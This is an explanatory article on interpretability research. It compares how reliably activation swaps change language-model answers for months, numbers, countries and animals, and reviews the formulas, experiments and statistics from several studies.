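# Activation swaps of months, numbers, countries and animals in language models, and why they succeed or fail

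## What an activation swap is and which categories are compared

An activation swap changes a language model's internal state while the model processes a prompt. It replaces the model's representation of one member of a category (the source) with its representation of another (the target), without changing the words of the prompt. For example, if the prompt asks for the capital of France and the swap replaces France with China, the model answers "Beijing" if the swap succeeds. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks produce their outputs, use swaps to test cause and effect. Finding "France" in the internal state shows only that the information is there, so they edit the state and check whether the answer changes, which would show that the state helped produce it.

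Activation swaps work well for some categories and badly for others. Because months and numbers come in a fixed order, one might expect them to be easier to swap than countries or animals. Testing this requires first knowing what the edit does, since researchers use "swap" for several quite different edits.

### Tokens, layers and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. At each token position, every layer reads the current vector, computes something and adds the result to it. This running vector is called the residual stream. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) describes the process as a grid with one column per token and one row per layer. An activation here means the content of one cell in that grid. The paper's test model, Google's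 Gemma-3-4B-it, has 34 layers and 2,560 numbers in each vector.

At the bottom of the grid, the vector encodes little more than the token at that position. Between the bottom and the top, a mechanism called attention carries information from earlier positions to later ones, so an edit at the word "France" can change an answer several tokens later. At the top, the model multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix, the unembedding matrix, to get a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. It then converts these scores into probabilities for the next token.

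A list of 2,560 numbers is also a point in a space of 2,560 dimensions, and much interpretability work assumes that concepts correspond to directions in that space. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) describes this assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, as the view that activations decompose into concepts along single, roughly orthogonal directions. On this view, the activation at "France" might be a large step along a France direction plus smaller steps along directions for Europe, capitalized words and much else. The dot product of the activation with a direction then measures how strongly that concept is present.

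Cosine similarity measures the overlap between two directions. It is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. When it is close to 0, the directions are near-orthogonal, and moving an activation along one barely changes its component along the other. A space of a few thousand dimensions has room for far more near-orthogonal directions than it has dimensions, so a model can keep a great many concepts separate. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) accept most of this picture but dispute that a single direction is always enough to represent a concept. They found that models represent the days of the week and the months of the year in planes, which matters for month swaps.

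### Three edits that go by the name of a swap

An activation swap replaces the whole activation at one layer and token position, which makes it the bluntest kind of edit. The experimenter runs the model on a base prompt and a second prompt, copies the activation from the second run over the corresponding one in the base run, and lets the base run continue. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) define this as an interchange intervention in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, and it is also commonly called activation patching. Zahedi and colleagues gave Gemma a prompt whose last question is just the word "France", which the model answers with "Paris". They then copied in the activation from the same prompt with "Japan" in place of "France". Across many country pairs, this swap produced the new country's capital 99% of the time. Because the swap transfers everything the model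 had computed at that position, including information from earlier tokens, Zahedi and colleagues treat it as a ceiling for more selective edits. It shows that the activation contains the information, but not which part of the activation holds it.

A subspace swap is more selective. It replaces only the part of the activation that lies in a space of a few dimensions fitted to a whole category. Engels and colleagues built theirs for weekdays and months as follows:

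1. Collect the activations at the day or month token over many prompts, and keep the five directions along which they vary most.
2. Fit a linear map from those five coordinates to a circle on which each day or month has its own angle.
3. To put Friday in the place of Monday, write in the point on the circle that belongs to Friday. No second run of the model is necessary, only the label "Friday".
4. Set the rest of the activation to its average over all the prompts.

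Engels and colleagues included the last step because a model may hold the same information elsewhere in the activation, where it could interfere with the edit. Their swap changes more than the name suggests, since the average erases most other traces of Monday as well. They also tried a narrower version, which copies the five dimensions from another run and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

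A subspace can have far more than two dimensions. In *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3-8B infers a relation from examples in its prompt. They corrupted the examples, then restored 68 to 73 of the activation's 4,096 dimensions from a clean run, which recovered 78.8% of the lost accuracy. Restoring all the other dimensions instead recovered none of it. Their "concept swaps" exchange relations rather than individual countries or months, but the comparison with the remaining dimensions is a useful control for any subspace edit. They also warn, as others have, that editing a subspace can steer a model's output even if the unedited model doesn't use that subspace.

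The coordinate swap changes the least of the three. It needs only two directions, one for the source and one for the target. It exchanges the activation's coordinates along them and leaves everything else unchanged. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) used it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, on the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but when they swapped spider for ant inside the model, its most likely answer changed from 8 to 6.

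In Gemma, the success rate depends on the type of edit. On the country pairs where copying the cell succeeded 99% of the time, a two-direction swap in the experiments of Zahedi and colleagues succeeded for 73% at its best layer, although it moved the activation by only 1 to 5% of its length. On antonyms, copying the cell succeeded for 80% and the two-direction swap for none. A failed two-direction swap is therefore weak evidence that the activation lacks the information, because the two directions may not capture it.

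The three edits also differ in where researchers apply them. Engels and colleagues edit one token at one layer, as do Zahedi and colleagues, whereas Gurnee and colleagues edit every token position across a band of middle layers. Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens*, a post on a site that hosts interpretability tools, reports that swaps were easy to overdo in smaller models, where good results required editing fewer layers.

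### The formula, and two worked examples

A coordinate swap needs a direction for each word. Gurnee and colleagues get these directions from a method they call the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A small change to the residual stream at layer ℓ passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final vectors at that position and at later ones. The Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives that gives the size of the shift for each possible small change. Gurnee and colleagues average this matrix over token positions and a thousand prompts, which removes effects specific to a single prompt and gives one matrix J_ℓ per layer. They then multiply it by the unembedding matrix W_U. Each row of the product W_U J_ℓ corresponds to one token in the vocabulary and is that token's J-lens vector at layer ℓ. Moving the residual stream in this direction makes the model more likely, on average across many contexts, to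 produce the token now or later. A word that the model splits into several tokens has no J-lens vector of its own.

Write v_s and v_t for the J-lens vectors of source and target, h for the activation, and V = [v_s v_t] for the matrix with the two vectors as its columns. The coordinates are

c = V†h = (c_s, c_t),

where V† is the pseudoinverse of V. In words, c_s and c_t are the amounts of v_s and v_t that together reproduce as much of h as these two vectors can. The edited activation is

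h + V(σ(c) − c),

where σ exchanges the two entries of c. Since σ(c) − c = (c_t − c_s, c_s − c_t), multiplying out gives the change

(c_t − c_s) v_s + (c_s − c_t) v_t = (c_t − c_s)(v_s − v_t).

An activation swap moves the activation in the direction that points from the source's vector to the target's. The size of the move depends on how much more of the source than of the target the activation contains, so the swap does nothing if the two amounts are equal.

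In this example, the two vectors have length 1 and the activation has c_s = 3 and c_t = 1. The table shows what happens to the part of the activation in the plane of the two vectors, first when they are at right angles and then when the cosine between them is 0.8.

| | Cosine 0 | Cosine 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| v_s and v_t | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) |
| Activation before the swap | (3, 1) | (3.8, 0.6) |
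| Change, −2(v_s − v_t) | (−2, 2) | (−0.4, 1.2) |
| Activation after the swap | (1, 3) | (3.4, 1.8) |
| Length of the change | 2.83 | 1.26 |
| Readings of source and target before | 3 and 1 | 3.8 and 3.4 |
| Readings of source and target after | 1 and 3 | 3.4 and 3.8 |

When the cosine between the two vectors is 0, the activation's coordinates equal its readings (its dot products with the vectors). At cosine 0.8 they differ, because the reading for each vector also includes most of the coordinate along the other. The target reading is already 3.4 before the swap, so the swap changes little.

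Overlap can also make the edit larger. Suppose that the readings, rather than the coordinates, are 3 and 1 in both cases. At cosine 0 the coordinates are still 3 and 1. At cosine 0.8 they become about 6.1 and −3.9, their difference is 10, and the step has a length of 6.3, more than twice that of the orthogonal case. The size of the edit therefore depends on the readings as well as the cosine. When two words have similar directions, the edit is small if the activation has a high reading on both and large if it has a high reading on only one.

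This kind of overlap is normal, since J-lens directions are generally not orthogonal, as *J-Comm* (2026), a paper on communication between AI agents, notes. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports the effects of pushing along single J-lens vectors in 19 language models. The more another word's vector overlapped with the one used, the more the push tended to raise that other word too, with an average rank correlation of 0.70.

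Researchers can also multiply the change by a swap strength, α. A plain exchange has α = 1. With α = 2, the orthogonal example goes from (3, 1) to (−1, 5), so the source reading falls below zero and the target reading rises above the source's original 3. The unedited model may seldom or never produce such a state. Zahedi and colleagues use a slightly different rule, which removes the source's reading entirely and adds a multiple of it along the target. Their rule turns (3, 1) into (0, 4) at strength 1 and into (0, 7) at strength 2, the setting for their country test. Strengths from the two papers are therefore not on the same scale.

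Under this formula, exchanging the coordinates twice restores the original, so a swap over a band of layers cannot simply repeat the exchange at each layer. This is presumably why Gurnee and colleagues "clamp" their swaps, holding the coordinates at fixed values.

### Cyclic, ordinal and unordered categories

The members of a cyclic category form a loop. The standard examples are months, where January follows December, and days of the week. The members of an ordinal category, such as numbers, letters of the alphabet or ages, form a line that does not loop back. Countries and animals are unordered. One can rank countries by area or animals by weight, but nothing in the category itself makes Japan the next country after France.

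These definitions describe the categories themselves, and whether a model's activations mirror them has to be measured. The simplest arrangement for an unordered category would give each member its own axis, with all members the same distance apart. Engels and colleagues give dog breeds as a hypothetical example of a category that a model might represent this way.

The prompts differ in the question as well as the category. Engels and colleagues used calendar arithmetic, such as finding the month four months after January, which draws directly on the order of the months. Gurnee and colleagues asked for a country's capital, language or continent, where order does not help. A difference in results between two studies may therefore come from the question as much as from the category.

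### Measures of success

The strictest common measure is top-1 success, the share of trials in which the answer that fits the target becomes the model's most likely next token. The interchange intervention accuracy of Chauhan and colleagues is also all-or-nothing, but their models choose among only three answers (true, false and unknown), so an edit that merely confused the model would often produce the right one by chance. That is very unlikely when the answer can be any word in the vocabulary, but a control edit is still worthwhile. On the two fact-lookup tasks of Zahedi and colleagues, a change of the same size in a random direction succeeded for at most 1% of pairs.

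Softer measures can show that a swap partly worked. Suppose that before a swap from France to China the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and "Beijing" 0.001, and that afterwards it gives them 0.5 and 0.4. The swap fails by the top-1 measure, but "Beijing" has risen to second place and the natural logarithm of its probability has gone up by about 6. Some researchers count how often the target's answer reaches the top five. Engels and colleagues report the average logit difference, which is the score of the original answer minus that of the target's answer. In one of their weekday tests on the model Mistral 7B, the average was −2.58, which corresponds to odds of about thirteen to one in favor of the target's answer. But the average can be well below zero even when a fair number of individual trials fail, so a category may look easy to swap by logit difference and only moderately easy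 by top-1 success.

### The expectation and the candidate explanations

The most direct comparison comes from Gurnee and colleagues, who applied the same coordinate swap to countries, months, animals and number words, and found that countries, an unordered category, swapped most reliably. This contradicts the expectation that cyclic and ordinal categories swap more readily because their members lie on a common curve, or manifold. Much of the motivation for that expectation comes from Wurgaft and colleagues, who moved activations from one weekday, month, letter or age to another. Edits along the fitted curve shifted the model's answers smoothly through the values in between, while edits along a straight line made them jump. They concluded that good control depends on following the right geometry. This suggests that categories with a simple shared geometry are the easiest to edit, but they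 did not test that idea, since their tasks did not include countries or animals.

There are four possible explanations for such differences. First, a shared shape may be what makes swaps succeed: if all the months lie on one curve, a few numbers fix which month an activation represents, and replacing those numbers is enough. Second, swaps may fail for unordered categories because each member has its own nearly orthogonal direction, so no path leads from one member to the next. Third, attribute entanglement may interfere with swaps if a model stores the many facts about a country or an animal in overlapping parts of one activation. A single steering direction may similarly entangle several concepts, according to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026). Fourth, the outcome may have little to do with shape and depend instead on whether the later layers compute the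 answer from the representation that the swap changes.

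## What happened when four categories were swapped in the same way

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues tested whether a single internal representation can feed many different computations, a property they call broadcast. If the model keeps one shared representation of France, the parts of the network that look up its capital, language and continent should all use it, and replacing it once should change all three answers. They ran the same test on months, animals and number words, so the four categories can be compared, although that was not the study's aim.

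### The design

For each category, Gurnee and colleagues chose four members and wrote four prompt templates, which they call functions, for a total of 16 prompts per category. Each function prompts for a different fact about the member. The country functions include "the capital of France is", "most people in France speak" and "France is on the continent of".

They ran each prompt three times with an edit, once for each of the other three members as the target. Each function therefore has 4 × 3 = 12 pairs of source and target, which gives 48 trials per category and 192 in the whole experiment. Swapping France for China and swapping China for France are separate trials, because the first starts from a prompt about France and the second from a prompt about China.

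The edit was the clamped coordinate swap along J-lens vectors. For a given source and target, it was identical for all four functions, so it contained no information about whether the question was about a capital or a continent. A swap counted as a success only if the model's top-1 output was the correct answer for the target, so after a swap from France to China the continent prompt had to produce "Asia". The model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, the paper's default.

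### The counts

At swap strength 1, 76 of the 192 trials (40%) succeeded, and at strength 2, 101 (53%) did. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, treats these totals as meaningful evidence that different questions reuse the same concept, but not as evidence that the concept fully controls the answer.

Success rates differed greatly between categories, which the totals don't show. At strength 1, country swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials and number-word swaps in none, leaving 34 successes for months and animals together. Gurnee and colleagues describe the month swaps as partly successful and the animal swaps as rarely successful, with months ahead. Months must therefore account for at least 18 of the 34, which gives the ranges in the table.

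| Category | Kind | Successes at strength 1 | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | unordered | 42 of 48 | 88% |
| Months | cyclic | 18 to 33 of 48 | 38–69% |
| Animals | unordered | 1 to 16 of 48 | 2–33% |
| Number words | ordinal | 0 of 48 | 0% |
| All four | | 76 of 192 | 40% |

Countries ranked first in this table, followed by months, animals and number words. If a shared curve made categories easy to swap, months and number words should have ranked highest. Only the ranking of months above animals fits that expectation.

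### What the failures looked like

When a swap failed, the model usually still gave the correct answer for the member named in the prompt. The target's answer had often moved in the ranking of likely next tokens, but it tended to remain below the top. Gurnee and colleagues infer that the swap pushed the activation in the right direction but not far enough. The results at strength 2 support this, since doubling the edit often put the target's answer first.

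Zahedi and colleagues found the same pattern in the much smaller Gemma-3-4B-it. When their two-direction swap failed, the model kept its original answer instead of switching to a wrong one. This makes it unlikely that failed swaps simply damage the model, because damage should produce unrelated words or a third member's answer fairly often. At least two explanations remain. The step may be too short, or the model may still be getting the original member from a part of the activation that the swap does not reach.

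Doubling the strength added 25 successes overall. Countries had only six failures left to correct, so at least 19 of the 25 came from the other three categories. The table compares every category at strength 1, so if months or animals need a larger push than countries, it partly ranks the categories by the strength they require. Gurnee and colleagues also found that failures were concentrated where the source was only weakly present before the swap (low workspace loading), which would make an exchange at strength 1 small.

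### How much the counts can support

With 48 trials per category, the underlying success rates are somewhat uncertain. The Wilson method, a standard formula for proportions, gives 95% confidence intervals of 75 to 94% for countries, 0 to 7% for number words, and 27 to 45% for months and animals combined. All three intervals are too narrow because the formula assumes the trials are independent, which they are not.

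The 48 country trials come from only four countries and four questions. Each country takes part in half of them, 12 times as the source and 12 times as the target. If one country had a poor J-lens vector, up to 24 trials could fail together. A question that the model answers unusually could make up to 12 fail. The swap from France to China counts four times, once per question, although it uses the same two vectors each time.

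A common correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between two trials in the same cluster. If each question is a cluster, m is 12. The value of ρ is a guess, but at 0.3 the divisor is 4.3, so 48 trials carry about as much information as 11 independent ones. The interval for countries then widens to 59 to 97% and the interval for number words to 0 to 26%, but the two still do not overlap.

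A second check does not require guessing the correlation. Any three country questions can account for at most 36 of the 42 successes, so each country question must have had at least 6 successes in its 12 trials. Every number question had 0 out of 12, so all four country questions did better than all four number questions. Of the 70 ways to divide eight questions into two groups of four, only two separate the high scores from the low ones. If the category made no difference, the probability of such a split would be about 3%. The same reasoning applies to words instead of questions, because at least 6 of the 12 trials with each country as the source must also have succeeded.

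So the gap between countries and number words is real for this model and this edit, but it does not show that order makes swaps harder. The sample for that question is the categories themselves, and there are only four, two ordered and two unordered. Both unordered categories would rank ahead of both ordered ones by chance one time in six. The actual ranking alternates between the two kinds: countries, months, animals, number words.

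In the pooled trials, swaps succeeded between 43 and 58 times out of 96 for the unordered categories and between 18 and 33 times out of 96 for the ordered ones. But the pooled totals obscure large differences within each kind. Out of 48 trials per category, countries had at least 26 more successes than animals, and months had at least 18 more than number words. Order cannot explain the gap between countries and animals, since neither category has one, and whatever does explain it may also account for some of the gap between countries and number words.

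The experiment also covers only one model, and swap success can vary by model. Gurnee and colleagues ran another test with 50 two-hop questions, which require an unstated intermediate step, as in the question about the legs of the animal that spins webs. Swapping the intermediate succeeded for 54% of the questions on Claude Haiku 4.5 and for 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The researchers did not break these results down by category, so the test does not show whether a different model would rank countries, months and animals differently.

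### The questions differ as well as the categories

The four categories could not share the same four questions, because months have no capitals and countries have no successors, so some of the gaps in the table may come from the questions. The questions differ in whether the answer belongs to the same category as the swapped word. Asking for the capital or language of France does not produce another country as the answer, but a question about the relation between numbers or months may well have another number or month as its answer.

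This matters because the swap acts at every token position, including the last one, where the model forms its answer. For example, the model's original answer to "Which month comes after March?" is April. If the swap replaces March with April, the correct answer becomes May. The swap changes the coordinate along the April direction, and April is also the original answer. At the final position, the swap may therefore alter the answer directly, as well as changing the month in the question.

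The opposite case is just as awkward. If the prompt asks which month comes after April and the swap replaces April with March, the correct answer becomes April, so the swap has to make the model output the word it is removing from the activations.

Such collisions could be common. With four consecutive months and a question about the next month, the target is the original answer in three of the 12 pairs and the source is the new answer in another three, so half of the trials would involve a collision. A question about capitals would produce none. Collisions could therefore lower the scores of ordered categories regardless of how the model arranges their members. They would not alone explain a score of zero for number words, because even in this example half of the pairs have no collision.

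Some questions also need a more precise swap than others. There are only a few continents, so a swap that makes the activation vaguely Asian is enough to change the answer from "Europe" to "Asia", even if the activation doesn't represent China in particular. Every number has a different next number, so a vague swap will give the wrong answer. Questions about a country's capital need the same precision, but a category has an advantage if one or two of its four questions can be answered correctly after a vague swap.

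A cleaner design would vary the category and the type of question separately. Some questions about countries have another country as the answer, as in "The country that borders Portugal is", and some questions about months have an answer that isn't a month, such as the season or the number of days. If month swaps did as well as country swaps when the answer was outside the category, and both did poorly when it was inside, the type of question would explain the gap. If country swaps did better on both types, the cause would have to be how the model represents or uses the categories.

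Other experiments in the same paper show how much the task can matter. Swapping number words never worked in the four-category test, but Gurnee and colleagues changed numerical answers with J-lens swaps in two other settings. In one, the model read a short passage and was asked how many characters a line contained. It answered 46, but a swap that mapped every count in the forties to the corresponding count in the sixties changed the answer to 65. When the model was asked for the first letter of the count instead, the same swap changed its answer from "F" to "S", the correct letter for a number in the sixties. Across 11 passages, the answers to both questions reliably followed the swap.

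The other setting was the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, in which the model computes 21, then 42, then 49. Swapping 21 for 63 made 133 the most likely answer, which is 63 × 2 + 7. Swapping 42 for 63 instead made 70 the most likely answer, which is 63 + 7. Both answers are arithmetically correct for the step at which 63 was inserted. Swapping the original operands 17 and 4, however, had almost no effect. The zero for number words therefore applies to particular words and questions, and does not mean that this kind of edit cannot change a model's numbers.

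Animals also did better elsewhere, as in the spider-to-ant swap. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of a member of a category and then name it. They used 14 categories, including countries and animals, and swapped the chosen member for one that was not among the model's ten most likely choices. The new member reached the top five in 88% of trials. This test is easier than the four-category one because the model only has to name the member, not look up a fact about it, and fifth place counts as a success. The 88% figure pools all 14 categories, so it doesn't show how well animals did on their own.

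### Repeats on open-weight models

Claude's weights are not public, so outside researchers can repeat the experiment only on open-weight models. Those who have tried swaps on those models have mostly used countries.

The code repository *JLence* reimplements the J-lens for small models from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families. A single activation swap from France to China changed the answers to questions about capital, language, continent and currency, and all four new answers fit China. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, "Paris" had a probability of 0.45 before the swap, and "Beijing" had 0.42 after it. For the continent question, "Asia" reached 0.96. This supports the country result of Gurnee and colleagues in models far smaller than Claude, but the test covered only one pair of countries and no other category.

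The repository also includes a control that bears on how to interpret a successful country swap. It applies the same France-to-China edit to a question about the capital of Germany. An edit that affects only France should leave "Berlin" in place. The results were mixed:

- In the Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the control held, and "Beijing" stayed at a probability of about 0.005.
- In the Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, "Berlin" fell from 0.48 to 0.008.
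- In the Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, "Berlin" had a probability of 0.58 before the edit, and "Beijing" had 0.72 after it.

In the Gemma model, the swap worked at least as well on Germany as on France. *JLence* describes the edit as, in effect, changing any European country to China. A trial counts as a top-1 success whether the edit replaced France specifically or a broader notion of a European country, so the success rate cannot distinguish these cases. Some of the 42 successes in Claude could also have come from replacing a broader notion. The larger Qwen model passed the control and the still larger Gemma model failed it, so size alone does not show whether Claude would pass.

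Zahedi and colleagues come closer to giving results by category. They tested four relations on Gemma with the same prompt format, five worked examples followed by a question. The table shows the results for all four, including the country and antonym results given earlier.

| Relation | Two-direction swap | Whole activation copied |
|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 73% | 99% |
| Product to company | 45% | 95% |
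| English word to French word | 1% | 88% |
| Word to its antonym | 0% | 80% |

None of these relations involves an ordered category, yet the two-direction swap's success rate ranges from 0% to 73%, so the swap can work well or badly on unordered categories. The results in the right-hand column vary far less, so the ranking of categories depends heavily on which edit is used.

Even the advantage of countries depends on which directions the researcher chooses. The logit lens, an older method, takes a word's direction from the unembedding matrix without correcting for the layers in between. With the same countries, prompts and model, at the layer where the J-lens swap succeeded for 73% of country pairs, a swap along logit-lens directions succeeded for 2%.

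Zahedi and colleagues also looked for what distinguishes the relations that swapped well. At a country's own token, the J-lens ranks that country first or second among all words from the first layer onward. At the tokens of the antonym and translation words, it ranks the word only about 200th at layer 4, so the J-lens vector poorly reflects how the model represents the word there. Words with more dictionary senses ranked worse. Zahedi and colleagues attribute this to averaging, because the J-lens keeps only the effects a word has consistently across many contexts, and the effects of a word like "flat" vary more than those of a name like "France".

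This could also put some months at a disadvantage, since "March" and "May" have other meanings in English. But Zahedi and colleagues did not test months, and the idea would not obviously explain why animals do so badly, because many animal names have one dominant meaning.

In two-hop questions, they swapped an unstated state or country at the token of a city inside it. One prompt asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and replacing Texas with California at the "Dallas" token changed the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". Such swaps could redirect the answer 92 to 98% of the time. The Texas example used strength 4, twice the strength used in their country-to-capital test. States and countries are again unordered, so this is further evidence that places swap well, but the test had no cyclic or ordinal category for comparison.

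Other work on open models also leaves out the four-category swap. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned from an outside researcher, reports a replication on Qwen 3.6 27B but does not list the swap among its experiments. In *jspace lenses*, the Hugging Face user solarkyle published fitted J-lenses for five open-weight models, along with data on trivia questions and emotional states, but no swaps by category. A proper repeat would be fairly easy because Gurnee and colleagues released their raw prompts and fitted lenses are already available. A researcher would mainly need to choose category members that are single tokens and questions that the smaller model can answer.

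### The expectation rests on separate studies

No study appears to have found, using one method and one model, that months or numbers swap more readily than countries. In the four-category experiment, months swapped more readily than animals, which is the only direct support for the expectation that ordered categories are easier to swap than unordered ones. The remaining support comes from comparing separate studies of ordered and unordered categories.

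Studies of ordered categories have reported strong results. *Context Is King* (2026) gives success rates for patches between weekdays and between months in seven open-weight Gemma and Qwen models. In the largest model of each family, month patches succeeded in 98% of trials in the natural context and in 100% when the context imposed a scrambled arrangement, compared with 8% expected by chance. The circle edits of Engels and colleagues and the curve edits of Wurgaft and colleagues are consistent with these results.

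The success rates in *Context Is King* need some care, partly because they come from the layer where each patch worked best. The smaller Qwen models also reached 100% for months in the natural context, but only the largest model in each family had a deep layer where month patches both worked reliably and passed a control that applied the patch in the wrong place. In the smallest Gemma model, patches in the natural context never worked for weekdays or months. *Context Is King* left out a Llama model with 8 billion parameters because it formed no usable map of the categories.

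The comparison with countries depends on which country result is used. Zahedi and colleagues obtained 73% by swapping two directions and 99% by copying the whole activation, in the same model and for the same relation. A month rate of 98% makes the cyclic category look much easier to edit when compared with the 73%, but this apparent advantage could be entirely due to the editing method, since it disappears when the 99% is used instead.

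## How months and numbers share a simple shape, and what a swap can do with it

Months and numbers should be easy to swap because their activations have a simple shape. In the right plane, a model's activations for the twelve months form a ring in calendar order, so a single angle identifies each month. Replacing March with July should then require changing only that angle, whatever else the activation contains.

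### How the rings came to light

Engels and colleagues found the rings through a search that was not specific to months. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn a large dictionary of directions and rebuild each activation from a few of them. An autoencoder tends to cover a circle with many directions that all lie in the circle's plane. These directions have high cosine similarity, so grouping similar directions should reveal the plane. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, they sorted about 25,000 directions into 1,000 groups. For roughly 500 of these, they plotted the activations that each group could rebuild. Three groups gave rings, one each for weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century.

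A similar search in Mistral 7B found the weekdays and months again. The word "winter" fell between December and January on the month ring. The researchers looked through about 2,000 groups and found no other clear case in that model, so such shapes may be uncommon, although they could not rule out that their method had missed some.

A model can contain a ring without using it. GPT-2 answered 8 of 49 weekday-arithmetic questions and 10 of 144 month questions correctly, about as many as it would by guessing. Mistral 7B answered 31 weekday and 125 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. Engels and colleagues therefore tested the rings in these two larger models, editing them with 294 weekday swaps and 1,584 month swaps per model.

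In the early layers, writing a new point on the circle moved the answer almost as much as copying the whole activation from another prompt. It usually moved the answer more than copying the five-dimensional subspace around the circle, but that comparison favors the circle edit because only the circle edit also averages out the rest of the activation. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the weekday or month to the final token and an edit at the original token comes too late.

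In Mistral, Engels and colleagues tried 100 angles in the plane, at distances from zero to twice the circle's radius, and the model's answer depended mainly on the angle. They also fitted a circle at layer 8 and used it at layer 6, where the edit did almost nothing (an average logit difference of 0.03). The plane from the autoencoder, also found at layer 8, still worked at layer 6 (−2.32). A failed edit may therefore mean only that the researcher fitted the plane badly.

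### March to July as a rotation

Suppose the months are spaced 30 degrees apart on a circle of radius 1, with January at 0 degrees. March is then at 60 degrees, with coordinates (0.5, 0.87), and July is at 180 degrees, at (−1, 0). Replacing March with July means rotating by 120 degrees or adding the vector (−1.5, −0.87). If the model is asked for the month four months later, and it adds four months by rotating another 120 degrees, its answer changes from July to November.

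The straight-line distance between two months separated by an angle θ is 2 sin(θ/2) radii. Adjacent months are 0.52 radii apart, March and July are 1.73 apart, and opposite months such as March and September are 2 apart. An edit produces the wrong month if its angle is off by more than 15 degrees, and that month is a neighbor of the intended one unless the error exceeds 45 degrees. For weekdays, the margin is about 26 degrees. Real rings are close to evenly spaced. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) measured gaps of 44 to 60 degrees between adjacent weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B, where even spacing would give 51.

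A weak swap that covers half the distance from March to July ends at 120 degrees, the angle for May, but at half the radius. If only the angle mattered, weak swaps would often give the answer for a month in between. But in the four-category experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, failed swaps usually left the original answer in place.

### Whether errors fall on neighbors

Engels and colleagues report their swaps only as average logit differences, so readers can't tell which month a failed swap produced. They do list every wrong answer the unedited models gave. The last column of the table shows how many wrong answers would fall on a neighbor if they were spread evenly over the other months or days.

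| Model and task | Wrong answers | One step from the right answer | Expected if spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, months | 19 of 144 | 18 | 3.5 |
| Mistral 7B, weekdays | 18 of 49 | 13 | 6 |
| Llama 3 8B, months | 1 of 144 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, weekdays | 20 of 49 | 9 | 6.7 |

Mistral's errors match the prediction well, but their direction suggests a different cause. Of its 18 near misses on months, 17 were one month too early, and all 13 near misses on weekdays were one day too early. If the errors came from a blurred position on a ring, the model should miss in both directions about equally. A model that miscounts by one would make this kind of error. Most of the month errors also came on questions about seven or more months ahead.

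Llama's weekday errors do not follow the ring. Eighteen of its 20 wrong answers were Tuesday or Thursday, whatever the question, so it seems to default to certain words. The probabilities a model assigns to answers it does not give are better evidence for the prediction. Wurgaft and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B puts most of its probability on the right weekday and most of the rest on the days next to it.

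### Numbers lie on several circles and a line

Numbers do not wrap around, so one circle cannot represent them all. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that models represent numbers by combining several circles with a straight line, a shape they call a generalized helix. They ran GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on the integers from 0 to 360. The activations after the first layer had strong patterns that repeated every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. For the numbers from 0 to 99, the position of the activations along their direction of greatest variation also rose almost in a straight line.

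They modeled the activation for a number a as a matrix C times nine functions of a: a itself, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. They fitted C by linear regression.

To change 3 into 8, an edit on the helix must move the point half a turn around the period-10 circle, which tracks the last digit. It must also move the point half a turn around the period-2 circle, because 3 is odd and 8 is even. The point stays where it is on the period-5 circle, since both numbers leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. It moves 18 degrees around the period-100 circle and five units along the line. If the edit gets only some of these right, the resulting point doesn't correspond to any number.

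To test the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the activation at the first number of an addition problem with the helix's value for another number, then measured how much the logit of the new correct sum rose. They compared this with copying the whole activation, copying only its nine main directions of variation, and using a polynomial curve with the same number of terms. The table gives the rise at the best layer, averaged over 100 pairs of prompts. The symbol // means division that drops the remainder.

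| Task | Whole activation | Nine main directions | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| a // 5 | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.88 |
| x − a = 0, solve for x | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

For addition, swapping in the helix achieved 86% of the effect of swapping in the whole activation. A helix fitted to numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone does not explain the result. Removing the helix's dimensions from the activation hurt addition about as much as removing the whole activation.

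The helix does less well on other tasks. Solving x − a = 0 only requires repeating a, but the helix gives 68% of the full effect, less than the nine main directions do. The activation for a number evidently contains useful information that the helix doesn't capture.

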